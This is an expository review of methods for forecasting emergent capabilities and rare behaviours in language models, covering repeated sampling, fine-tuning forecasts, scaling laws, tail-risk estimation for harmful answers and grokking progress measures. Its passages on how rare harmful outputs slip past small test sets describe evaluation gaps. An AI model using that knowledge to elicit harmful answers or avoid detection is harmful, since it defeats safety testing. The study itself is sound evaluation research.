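Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) write in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that forecasting can work very well once scores rise above chance. They credit OpenAI with predicting some of GPT-4's abilities from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, although Berti and colleagues note that OpenAI did not disclose its method and acknowledged that some abilities remained unpredictable. Snell and colleagues knew of no method that could forecast an ability while scores were still at chance.

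### Counting rare successes

One remedy is to measure the flat part of the curve more finely. If a system succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For a success rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one success reaches 95% when $n = \ln 0.05 / \ln 0.999$, or about 3,000 attempts. A tester who makes 100 attempts has less than a 10% chance of seeing a success, and one who makes 1,000 will still miss the ability 37% of the time. Even 3,000 failures in a row are consistent with a rate of 1 in 10,000. At that rate, an attacker who can automate a million attempts would succeed about 100 times.

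Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how often a single attempt can miss harmful answers. They put 313 harmful requests to five small models with safety training. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. This experiment mostly measures willingness rather than skill, but the same arithmetic applies to skill. Rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so 3,000 attempts with one prompt don't establish the rate for another.

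Angell and colleagues also matched brute-force estimates of how often a model gives harmful answers while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They altered the internal activity of a copy of the model so that it gave harmful answers more often, sampled from that copy, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This method requires access to the model's internals, and it is less obvious how to push a model towards a skill it barely has than towards harmful answers.

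*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces PassUntil, a forecasting method based on repeated sampling. For each test question, the model generates answers until $r$ of them pass, up to a limit of around 100,000 attempts. If it needs $K$ attempts, the estimated success rate is $r/K$. Small models that would score zero on an ordinary test succeeded at rates around 1 in 100,000, and the rates rose steadily with model size.

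To extrapolate, Hu and colleagues used much the same formula that Schaeffer and colleagues had applied to whole answers. The success rate for a model with $N$ parameters is

$$P(N) = \exp\left(-cN^{-\alpha}\right),$$

so $\log(-\log P)$ plotted against $\log N$ is a straight line. They trained two series of models, one on computer code and the other on code mixed with general text. They fitted the line to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the scores of a model with 2.4 billion. They made each prediction twice, with one curve for the whole test and with a separate curve for each question. Where successes on a question were too rare to fit a curve, they used the model's loss on the correct answer to help.

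| Test and training text | Measured success rate | Error with one curve | Error with a curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), code | 5.99% | +9.3% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, mixed | 4.28% | +21% | +2.9% |
| Date Understanding, mixed | 0.35% | +9.0% | +1.7% |
| Emoji Movie (naming films from emojis), mixed | 0.26% | −8.7% | +19% |

The errors are percentages of the measured rate. The paper's abstract gives the 0.05% figure, which is the best of the four. The others are respectable, but the extrapolation is short. The target model was 1.6 times the size of the largest one in the fit and, because training text grew in proportion to size, used about 2.6 times the compute. It also failed at least 94% of the time on every test. The method correctly predicted a low success rate from even lower ones, which is useful, but these results don't show that it can predict a sharp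 rise in success.

The estimate $r/K$ is biased upward when $r$ is small, and Hu and colleagues set $r$ as low as 1 or 2 to save computation. With $r = 1$ and a true rate of 1 in 1,000, the average value of $1/K$ is about 7 in 1,000, because an occasional early success produces a very large estimate. Requiring at least two successes and using $(r-1)/(K-1)$ instead removes this bias. The forecasts and the measured rates share the bias, so it probably distorts the comparison between them less than it distorts the rates themselves. But a tester who wants to know whether a model succeeds at a dangerous task 1 time in 1,000 or 7 times in 1,000 should use the corrected version.

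Some tasks didn't follow the straight line. Hu and colleagues tried eight tasks that required a model to pick up unusual patterns from examples in the prompt. On five of them, the success rate rose faster than the formula allows. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, so there were too few points to judge. Hu and colleagues fitted curves to the five accelerating tasks afterwards, but say they are a long way from predicting how such tasks will behave.

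They tentatively suggest that a network may contain several mechanisms for solving the same task, each improving at its own speed. An invented example shows why this would defeat a forecast. Suppose a slow mechanism succeeds with probability $\exp(-5N^{-0.2})$ and a fast one with probability $\exp(-20/N)$, where $N$ is model size in arbitrary units, and the better one determines the result. At $N = 3$ the slow mechanism succeeds 1.8% of the time and the fast one 0.13%, so a tester sees almost no sign of the fast one. Extrapolating from sizes up to 3 gives a forecast of 8% at $N = 30$, but the actual rate is 51% because the fast mechanism now determines the result. More samples would make the early measurements more precise, but they wouldn't show which mechanism produced each success.

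### Training the small model on the task

Snell and colleagues fine-tuned a weak model (trained it further on examples of the task) instead of sampling it thousands of times, and looked at how much sooner the ability appeared. Like Du and colleagues, they plotted scores against pre-training loss and looked for the loss, $E$, at which the scores stop being flat.

Fine-tuning moves the bend to a higher loss, so weaker models show the ability, and more examples move it further. Snell and colleagues modelled the position of the bend as a function of the number of examples $D$:

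$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha}+C.$$

They then extended the formula down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gives the loss at which a model should begin to do the task without fine-tuning.

They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of openly published models. They fitted the formula to saved copies of the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored at or near chance on all four tests, and checked its predictions against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. All four predictions fell within 0.1 nats of the true bend (a nat is the unit of loss). To see how early the method could give a warning, they removed the later copies from the fit. It still worked with a 4.3-fold lead in training compute on MMLU and a 3.9-fold lead on GSM8K, but only 2.3-fold on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, and 1.9-fold on CommonsenseQA. For a model of fixed size, a fourfold lead means making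 the forecast a quarter of the way through the training needed to reach the bend. On GSM8K, however, one forecast narrowly failed while an earlier and a later one succeeded.

A tolerance of 0.1 nats can also allow a large error in model size. Snell and colleagues tried to forecast when models like Meta's Llama 2 would begin to solve APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The largest Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of them. They predicted that improvement would begin after loss fell about another 0.15 nats, which they estimated would take a model of about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. At this scale, a difference of 0.1 nats could therefore mean more than a doubling in size. Testing the forecast would require training a much larger model on the same data.

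Nobody fully understands why fine-tuning moves the bend in the performance curve. It may speed up a change inside the network, or it may bring out an ability that is already partly there. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* gives some evidence that much of the ability is already present. In its small models, copying a learned attention pattern into an earlier checkpoint brought out the ability before it would have appeared naturally.

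For safety testing, the main difficulty is getting the examples. The most informative fine-tuning sets often contained a few hundred examples, and for a dangerous task these may be hazardous. Snell and colleagues also expect fine-tuning to be less effective when an agent must combine many different skills, as many of the tasks that worry safety testers require.

### Predicting one score from others

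*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analyzes the scores of 77 existing models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming, without training any new models. Three weighted combinations of the scores accounted for about 97% of the variation between models. The first, roughly a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. Within a family, these measures rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Families differed mainly in how much ability they gained from a given amount of compute.

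If $S$ is the list of a model's three values, and $\sigma$ is the standard S-shaped function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1, the predicted accuracy on some harder task is

$$\sigma(\beta \cdot S + \alpha).$$

Ruan and colleagues fitted $\beta$ and $\alpha$ to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, then predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. They used four tasks from Wei's list of emergent abilities, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. With this many models, the supposed jumps became smooth S-curves. Ruan and colleagues could often predict where a curve would steepen from models that scored only slightly above chance, and their predictions had much lower squared error than those based on training compute. In a separate test, they predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from weaker models.

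They also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The predictions held up well. This test is stricter than leaving some existing models out of the fit, because nobody can adjust a formula to match results that don't exist yet.

The method needs some models that have begun to succeed at the task, because it can't be fitted if every model scores zero. It predicts a model's score on one test from that model's scores on other tests. An operator can measure those other scores on a running system, but a developer who wants a forecast before training must predict them first.

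Later work makes the approach look less dependable in general. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes predictions of task scores as much noisier than predictions of loss. It also cites evidence that training models on the tested tasks can make scores look more predictable but also introduce confounding changes over time. A formula fitted to many developers' models may therefore partly reflect how those developers prepare their models for tests.

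*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) followed the simple relation between loss and score that forecasters use. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, went up and down, showed no trend, were too noisy to interpret, or jumped suddenly. The trends also depended on choices that seem harmless. On one test, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which of two training datasets seemed better. CommonsenseQA scores rose steadily in one research group's experiments but went up and down in another's, which used different models, a different format and a different number of answer choices.

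The share of abilities that are unpredictable may be lower than 61%. One apparent lack of trend arose because the models covered too narrow a range of loss, and a better formula might capture some of the irregular curves. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that learns from the score histories of published models. Across 66 tasks, its average error in predicting accuracy was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for the usual S-shaped formula. However, the average could be small even if the forecast for one task was badly wrong.

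*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews this literature, reports that Mayilvahanan and colleagues found the match between loss and capability holds even across different architectures, provided the training data stays fixed. A system that updates its weights from users' sessions doesn't meet that condition, because its training data changes every day.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

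Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found that grading multiple-choice tests discards much of the predictable signal, even though these tests seem like the easy case because their answers are short and a computer can grade them. They followed individual questions through each step of the score calculation, using five model families and twelve widely used tests.

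The calculation starts with the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, out of everything it could write. The grader then considers only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. Finally, it marks the question right if the correct option has the highest probability. For each question, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely the result of each step correlated with training compute.

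On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the first probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. The rescaling reduced that share to about 40%, and choosing the top option reduced it further. The measures ranked in much the same order across the other tests and model families.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four choices. It gets the question right if it gives each wrong option 0.2, but wrong if it puts the remaining 0.6 on one of them. So a forecaster has to predict how the probability of each wrong option will change, as well as that of the right one. For a given probability on the correct answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by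 several orders of magnitude. These shifts don't cancel out over many questions, because moving probability between two wrong options matters only when one of them is close to overtaking the right one.

The Brier score gives partial credit, but it was about as hard to predict as the rescaled probability because it also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong options. In their earlier paper, Schaeffer and colleagues had found that jumps in LaMDA's results disappeared when they used the Brier score. Both findings can be right, because a continuous metric can show gradual improvement instead of a sudden jump and still leave a forecaster unable to predict when the improvement will begin.

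A designer could monitor the raw probability of the correct answer instead, since it follows compute closely. But that probability can rise while the model keeps failing, because a particular wrong answer can become even more likely at the same time.

### From a thousand prompts to a million

A model that hasn't changed can still surprise its operator when more people use it. A behaviour that never occurred in 1,000 test prompts may occur in the first million real ones, and the operator can mistake this for a capability jump.

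Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such cases from the tests. They gave each prompt a continuous risk, the probability $p$ that it draws out the unwanted behaviour, even if the behaviour never occurred in testing. They converted this to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that the share of prompts with scores above $\psi$, written $F(\psi)$, should follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale once $\psi$ is high enough:

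$$\log F(\psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten highest scores in the test set. The riskiest of $n$ prompts should have a score at about the point where $F = 1/n$, so the forecast is $\psi = -(\log n + b)/a$.

The researchers tested this forecasting method on Anthropic's Claude models, using prompts that asked for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The test sets had 100 to 1,000 prompts, and the simulated deployments had 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. With 900 test prompts and 90,000 in deployment, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. But the average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. Most of those must have involved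 tiny probabilities, because the average error in the probabilities themselves was below 0.02.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but is only a rough measure of useful help. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were correct about whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time.

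The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and a newer test found a problem with that assumption. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and the method underestimated the worst case for all eleven. An offensive first word is a crude proxy for serious harm, but consistent underestimates are worrying because they make a system look safer than it is.

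Schwarzer and Niekum explain that the forecast fails when a rare kind of prompt is much riskier than the rest. In an artificial test they built to show this, 0.32% of prompts were strong attacks. A random test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment with 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains no strong attacks, the fitted line describes only the ordinary prompts, and better statistical methods won't help if those prompts carry no information about the attacks.

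The researchers' remedy was to fine-tune the model so that forecasts from small test sets became accurate. In the artificial test, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. The training also needs examples of the rare prompts, so someone must already have found them.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) describes a method for finding rare failures in stages. Testers keep the prompts that produced the most severe responses, generate variations on them, and repeat the process with a stricter cutoff. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of four stages, the final behaviour has a probability of 1 in 10,000, but no single stage requires testers to find an event rarer than one in ten. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations and worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However,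 the researchers measured behaviours that come in degrees, such as extremely long answers, and drew their prompts from an artificial distribution. They warn that the resulting probabilities don't estimate how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

### What happens when nobody thought of the test

All these methods start from a task that somebody has chosen. They cannot be applied to a capability nobody thought to test, because there is no prompt to repeat 3,000 times and no set of examples for fine-tuning. Even *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), which has the most confident title in this literature, limits its claim to small models and named capabilities with known precursors inside the network.

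The methods also need a way to grade answers. PassUntil needs a grader that can check up to 100,000 attempts per question, and it works only when guessing scores close to zero, which rules out multiple choice. Jones and colleagues' method needs a way to recognise the harmful behaviour. An unforeseen ability has no grader, so it could appear in a transcript from an unrelated test and be scored as an ordinary answer or a failure.

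Lourie and colleagues found that it is hard to establish a stable relation between the monitored metric and the ability, even for known tasks. For an unknown task, nobody can fit the relation or notice when it stops holding.

Elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a system can do through prompts, tools or fine-tuning, is still partly possible when testers don't know which ability to look for. They can give a model good tools, plenty of time and many attempts, which may bring out such an ability. But they can't fine-tune the model on a task they haven't identified, or search for the prompt that unlocks it. Jones and colleagues point out that such searches can go wrong even for known behaviours, by finding cases too rare to matter in practice or by looking in the wrong place.

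Ruan and colleagues' results offer some help here. If one general factor accounts for most of the differences between models, a large rise in it makes many untested abilities more likely. An operator could reasonably treat such a rise as a reason to look for new abilities, though it wouldn't show which ones.

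## What is grokking, and can the jump be seen coming?

Repeated sampling and scaling curves forecast an ability from a model's scores. A developer training a network can also measure its internals, which may change before the scores do. Researchers have tested this idea most thoroughly on grokking, a sudden rise in accuracy on unseen examples long after a network has fitted its training examples. If a drift-based trigger can give advance warning of a jump during training, grokking experiments should provide evidence of it.

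### The original experiment

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to fill in tables of arithmetic. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round after 96 the way hours on a clock wrap round after 12. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network had no digits to work with. The researchers trained it on half of the table and tested it on the other half.

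The network got nearly every training example right in under 1,000 steps. It showed almost no improvement on the unseen half until about step 100,000, and came close to perfect accuracy there only near step 1,000,000. For most of the time before it improved, its loss on the unseen half got worse. Someone watching these curves could reasonably have concluded that the network had memorised its examples and would learn nothing more.

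The rise took hundreds of thousands of steps in this run. It looks almost vertical in the published graph because the step axis is logarithmic. Later experiments produced quicker rises, but "sudden" always describes the rise relative to the wait before it.

The wait depends heavily on the amount of training data. In a related task, combining rearrangements of five objects, the network needed about 25% to 30% of the table to generalise in reasonable time. In that range, removing 1% of the data made the median wait 40% to 50% longer. These increases compound, so cutting the data from 30% of the table to 25% makes the wait five to eight times as long. With plenty of data, accuracy on seen and unseen examples rose together, with no delayed jump.

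Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attributed the delay to the overall size of the network's weights. A network whose weights start too large fits its training data quickly, but it does well on unseen data only once its weights have drifted slowly into a narrower range of sizes. Using this account, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic, so grokking is neither limited to arithmetic nor inevitable.

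### Inside the network during the wait

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how one such network, a one-layer transformer, added two numbers modulo 113. The network was trained on 30% of the possible pairs and generalised after roughly 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

The network had learned to add by rotation. Picture a dial with 113 positions. Turning it by $a$ positions and then by $b$ leaves the pointer at $a+b$, and full turns drop out, which is addition modulo 113. The network in effect used five dials turning at different speeds. At frequency $k$, it converted a number $a$ into the sine and cosine of the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. It then combined the two numbers with a school trigonometry identity, in which $x$ stands for the angle $w_k a$ and $y$ for the angle $w_k b$:

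$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y.$$

Finally, it gave every possible answer $c$ a score, a weighted sum over the five frequencies:

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

Each cosine equals 1 at the right answer. A single cosine would be unreliable because some wrong answers score almost as well. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, since $14 \times 8 = 112$ is almost a full turn. At frequency 35, the same answer scores −0.99, so its total is lower than the right answer's when the cosines are added.

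Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Without the five frequencies, the network did no better than guessing. When they deleted everything except those frequencies, its loss fell by 70%.

They turned the deletions into two progress measures, quantities that change steadily before a visible jump. The restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies are kept, so it measures how well the rotation method works alone. The excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when only those frequencies are removed. It is low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the rotation method takes over.

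| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | still high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

By the end of circuit formation, the network had learned the rotation method, but the memorised part still spoiled its answers to unseen pairs. Training also included weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so favours solutions with small weights. The rotation method needed smaller weights than the memorised answers, so weight decay gradually removed the memorised part. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped during this cleanup, after the network had learned the method.

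The excluded loss therefore began to rise about 8,000 epochs before the visible jump, so a drift-based trigger could have raised an alarm at epoch 3,000. But testers would then have found the network doing no better than chance on unseen sums and cleared it. To find the hidden ability, they would have had to test the network with the memorised part removed, as the restricted loss does.

Nobody could have calculated either loss at epoch 3,000, because both require knowing which five frequencies the network ends up using, and Nanda and colleagues learned that from the finished network. They say they had no way to predict when the transition would happen. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers typically work out a mechanism at the end of training and then apply the resulting measure to earlier checkpoints.

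The warning also looks shorter when timed against test accuracy. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, timed it in 29 runs of a similar network, counting back from the step at which accuracy on unseen pairs reached 95%. The restricted loss was halfway down about 2,000 steps before that point, and the excluded loss was halfway up about 1,000 steps before it. But accuracy already averaged 16% 
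when 3,000 steps remained, compared with about 1% for guessing. Both losses start to move before their halfway points, so the true warning is longer. Still, by the time either had moved decisively, a tester with some unseen sums would also have noticed the improvement.

### Hidden progress without the answer

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, used a progress measure that doesn't require knowing the finished solution. They trained networks to tell whether a string of random bits had an odd or even number of ones in a few secret positions. With 50 bits and three secret positions, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions. A learner that has found two of the three still does no better than guessing, so accuracy doesn't measure partial progress.

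For most of the networks, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly. Barak and colleagues found good evidence that this was not random search, in which the network tries one set after another until it hits the right one, although it looks like it. Random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of a million trials did. Networks with the same starting weights also finished at similar times even when they were trained on different data.

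Barak and colleagues' mathematical analysis shows that, in many cases, the first training updates already push slightly harder on the weights for the secret positions than on the others, and further training amplifies the difference. They could see this by tracking the largest distance any weight had moved from its starting value. That distance grew gradually while accuracy was flat, and they could distinguish this pattern from training on noise.

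A drift-based trigger monitoring this distance could have given a warning, but only because the network had just one thing to learn. In the experiment with Basque text, the copy whose weights moved much further gained less.

Barak and colleagues also proved that, for a simplified network with at least three secret positions, the share of the run spent with an error of 49% or more approaches 100% as the strings get longer. With long enough strings, accuracy therefore gives little warning of the jump, because it improves by less than one percentage point for almost the whole wait.

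### Signals that arrive with the jump or after it

Several researchers have noticed that a network's weight matrices become simpler around the time it groks. The usual measure is effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions a matrix uses. If effective rank fell before accuracy rose, an operator could monitor rank for warning of the jump without any test questions.

Mehendale and Chopra found that the rank of a network's matrices falls too late to predict the jump. Their networks all fitted the training data within 250 steps, but took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to reach 95% accuracy on unseen pairs. Rank fell most steeply about 900 steps after that, regardless of how long the network had taken to get there. The fall began earlier, but in 28 of the 29 runs accuracy had already passed 10% by then. Forcing some of the matrices to have low rank from the start didn't bring the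 jump forward, which suggests that the fall in rank is a result of grokking.

Rank could still help confirm that a jump has happened, since it fell by about 60% in the networks that generalised and by 15% to 23% in those that didn't. But even this may not hold for a network that learns several things at once. Xu (2025), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, trained networks on three arithmetic tasks together. After they grokked, Xu kept only the 64 strongest directions of the change in each matrix, and average accuracy fell to between 3% and 87%, depending on the network and its settings. The training path as a whole was much simpler. Five directions were enough to recover at least 93% accuracy, but Xu calculated them from a record of the complete run.

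Weight size has similar limits. *ILDR* (2026), which proposes an alternative based on how cleanly a network separates different classes internally, notes that weight size usually shifts at or after the transition. In Nanda and colleagues' network, it did begin to fall during circuit formation, thousands of epochs before the jump, but the decline was smooth until it steepened sharply during cleanup. A smooth decline shows that weight decay is working, but not when the jump will come.

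### Proposed early warnings

Several groups claim to have found earlier signals. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) used oscillations in the loss early in training to predict whether a network would grok, but not when.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) concerns curvature, or how sharply the loss bends when the weights move sideways from the path that training follows. In arithmetic networks, this curvature grew by a factor of 10 to 1,000, starting 600 to 1,600 steps before the network generalised. Across 43 runs, the warning time followed

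$$\Delta t \propto t_{\text{grok}}^{1.27},$$

where $t_{\text{grok}}$ is the time at which the network generalised. Doubling the wait therefore makes the warning about 2.4 times as long. (The relation has to break down somewhere, or the warning would eventually be longer than the wait.) Suppressing movement in the sideways directions prevented grokking, but boosting the curvature didn't speed it up. High curvature alone may therefore not mean that a jump is coming.

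Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, proposes an indicator that needs no labelled examples. Yang attaches a simple clustering model to a network's hidden states, its internal representations of the inputs. The clustering model has a precision $\beta$, which is higher when it describes tighter clusters. If $z$ is a hidden state, the clustering model can begin to split the states into separate groups once $\beta$ exceeds

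$$\beta_c = \frac{1}{\lambda_{\max}(\mathrm{Cov}(z))}.$$

The denominator is the variance of the hidden states in the direction in which they spread out most. The indicator is the ratio $\beta/\beta_c$.

In the test closest to practical monitoring, Yang trained one image network normally for 50 epochs and weakened another by disabling a step that helps stop its representations from collapsing. The weakened network's indicator diverged from the normal run at epoch 2, about eight epochs before its accuracy did at epoch 10. The decline was gradual, and the weakened network ended with accuracy of about 25%, against 55% for the normal one.

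But Yang ran only one seed per condition and chose the thresholds for "departed" after seeing the results. Another network, trained with smaller batches, departed similarly early but reached about 70% accuracy, which was better than the normal network. An operator could have inferred from the alarm that the network was developing differently, but not whether it was getting better or worse. The method also needed a normal run for comparison, which may not exist for a product that adapts separately to each user.

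In Yang's grokking experiments, the ratio passed 1 within 34 to 60 steps in all 15 runs. The standard networks generalised at around step 8,900, so Yang describes the ratio as thousands of steps ahead of test accuracy. However, the ratio passed 1 just as early in the three runs that never generalised. Weight decay did predict the timing, and reducing it from 1.0 to 0.1 delayed generalisation from around step 8,900 to about step 147,000. The developer chooses the weight decay before training starts, so the ratio adds very little to what the developer already knows.

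### False alarms and alarms that come early

Yang's three runs that "never generalised" may simply have needed longer. They had no weight decay, and Yang stopped them after 50,000 steps, while runs with weight decay of 0.2 took about 88,000 steps to generalise. Power and colleagues' famous run also had no weight decay, and it generalised near step 1,000,000. However, Nanda and colleagues never saw their networks grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation.

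The same doubt applies to a signal that Mehendale and Chopra tested, which measures how closely a network's weights resemble the regular waves of the rotation method. It rose before the jump in nearly every transformer that generalised, but they reject it as an early warning because it also rose in all seven that failed to generalise within 25,000 steps. Six of those seven had weight decay of 0.1 or 0.3, and Yang's very similar network took about 147,000 steps to generalise at 0.1 and about 38,000 at 0.3. The signal in those six may therefore have been an early warning of a jump that would have come after 25,000 steps.

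Mehendale and Chopra ran a cleaner test by training five simpler networks on randomly shuffled answers. These networks had no rule to discover and so could never generalise. The signal still rose in all five, so these were false alarms.

A run that ran out of time is poor evidence of a false alarm, so Howe built networks that could not acquire the ability. An alarm counts as a success only if it comes before the jump, and the false-alarm rate must not exceed 5%. Howe also fixed the thresholds before testing them on new runs.

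Several promising signals failed under these rules. Howe studied 466 grokking runs on arithmetic and handwritten digits. On the digits, a forecast that combined several internal signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay. Howe then changed the training recipe in ways that altered the usual relation between weight size and generalisation. The warning from weight size fell to zero, and the combined forecast also failed. A measure of what the network had learned still gave thousands of steps of warning, but it was prone to false alarms elsewhere.

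Another signal, which used no labels, at first seemed to warn of the jump 34,200 steps ahead. In a fresh test, it raised false alarms and mostly detected Howe's changes to the training recipe. Yang's eight-epoch result has not yet been tested this way.

### A jump predicted in advance

Howe did predict one kind of jump before it happened. The jump was in induction, a language model's ability to continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the last time. Before a small transformer can do this, it normally develops an attention head that looks back at the previous token. Howe used the strength of that head as the warning sign.

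In 30 tiny language models that differed only in their random seeds, the alarm came a median of 975 steps before the jump, or about 15% of the run. A threshold on the training loss ranked the models in order of their jumps equally well, but it gave a median warning of only 50 steps, when the jump was already under way.

Predicting the jump was easier than the correlation of 0.977 between alarm and jump times suggests. All 30 jumps happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so always guessing step 6,525 would never have been off by more than 875 steps. Howe's forecasts were still much more precise, with intervals that were typically 300 steps wide and contained the jump in all 15 models held back for testing.

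Howe then fixed the rule and applied it to new models. It gave correct intervals for all ten wider networks and for nine of the ten trained on a different invented language. It gave no false alarms for the six networks that could not learn induction. These were advance predictions, because Howe had committed to the rule before the results existed.

The rule failed when Howe designed a language to trigger false alarms. In this language, looking back one token helped with ordinary prediction, so networks developed the warning head even when they could not learn induction. The alarm went off in all ten networks that were blocked from learning it. Howe fixed this by also requiring an early sign of copying in the model's behaviour. The combined alarm produced no false alarms in those ten networks and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps in the networks that did learn induction. However, zero false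 alarms in ten networks is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about one in four.

Changing the learning rate or batch size also changed the length of the warning. Over 80 runs, though, the alarm came at a roughly constant point, about 84% of the time to the jump, so an alarm at step 5,000 implies a jump near step 5,950. This rule also held in a test on five new runs, but it requires a clear starting point. A product that has been learning from one user for months has no obvious step zero for learning a new skill.

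### Large language models

Results from larger models give some support to the idea of a precursor. Howe checked saved copies from three families of openly published language models, and the warning head appeared before induction in all three. These families usually have only one training run per configuration, with copies saved at widely spaced intervals, so they can't show how accurate a forecast for an individual run would be.

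Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, an openly published model with 7 billion parameters. Such a model sees most of its training text only about once, whereas the arithmetic networks see a small table thousands of times. Li and colleagues took ten evenly spaced checkpoints, trained each one lightly to follow instructions, and tested it on mathematics, programming, common sense and specialist knowledge.

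The researchers report "local" grokking, but no point at which the whole model suddenly began to generalise. They grouped pieces of training text by when the model's loss on them settled at a low level, and matched each group with similar test questions. Accuracy on a group's questions jumped some time after the loss on its training text had settled, with longer delays for harder material.

The way they sorted the questions makes these leaps hard to interpret. They concentrated on questions that the model eventually answered consistently, and grouped them by when it began to do so. Accuracy in such a group will rise sharply at about that point even if the model's overall ability is growing gradually. With only ten checkpoints, the measurements are also about a tenth of training apart. The evidence against one large jump across the model is therefore stronger than the evidence for many small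 ones, although a single skill can still change abruptly while overall ability improves smoothly.

Li and colleagues also propose a way to monitor progress that takes little compute. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only a few of the many subnetworks in a layer. After the loss had settled, the routes that different texts took through these subnetworks became more alike, and this similarity correlated strongly with test scores. An operator could calculate it from training text alone. But over ten checkpoints of a single run, almost any measure that rises steadily will correlate with ability, and the correlation doesn't show how early the measure would warn of a jump.

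### From a small network to an alarm

A progress measure can normally serve as a reassessment trigger only if someone has watched the ability form at least once. Howe could look for the warning head because earlier researchers had worked out how induction develops. No comparable precursor is available for skill at designing a pathogen, and finding one would require a model that already has the skill, plus a series of its earlier checkpoints. A product that learns separately for each user might eventually supply these. The developer could learn from the first copy that acquires a dangerous ability what to look for in the others, but would still have no warning for that first copy.

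Detecting a precursor also requires access to the network's internals, which an outside tester may not have. A precursor in the weights does not help predict jumps in a system that learns by saving notes.

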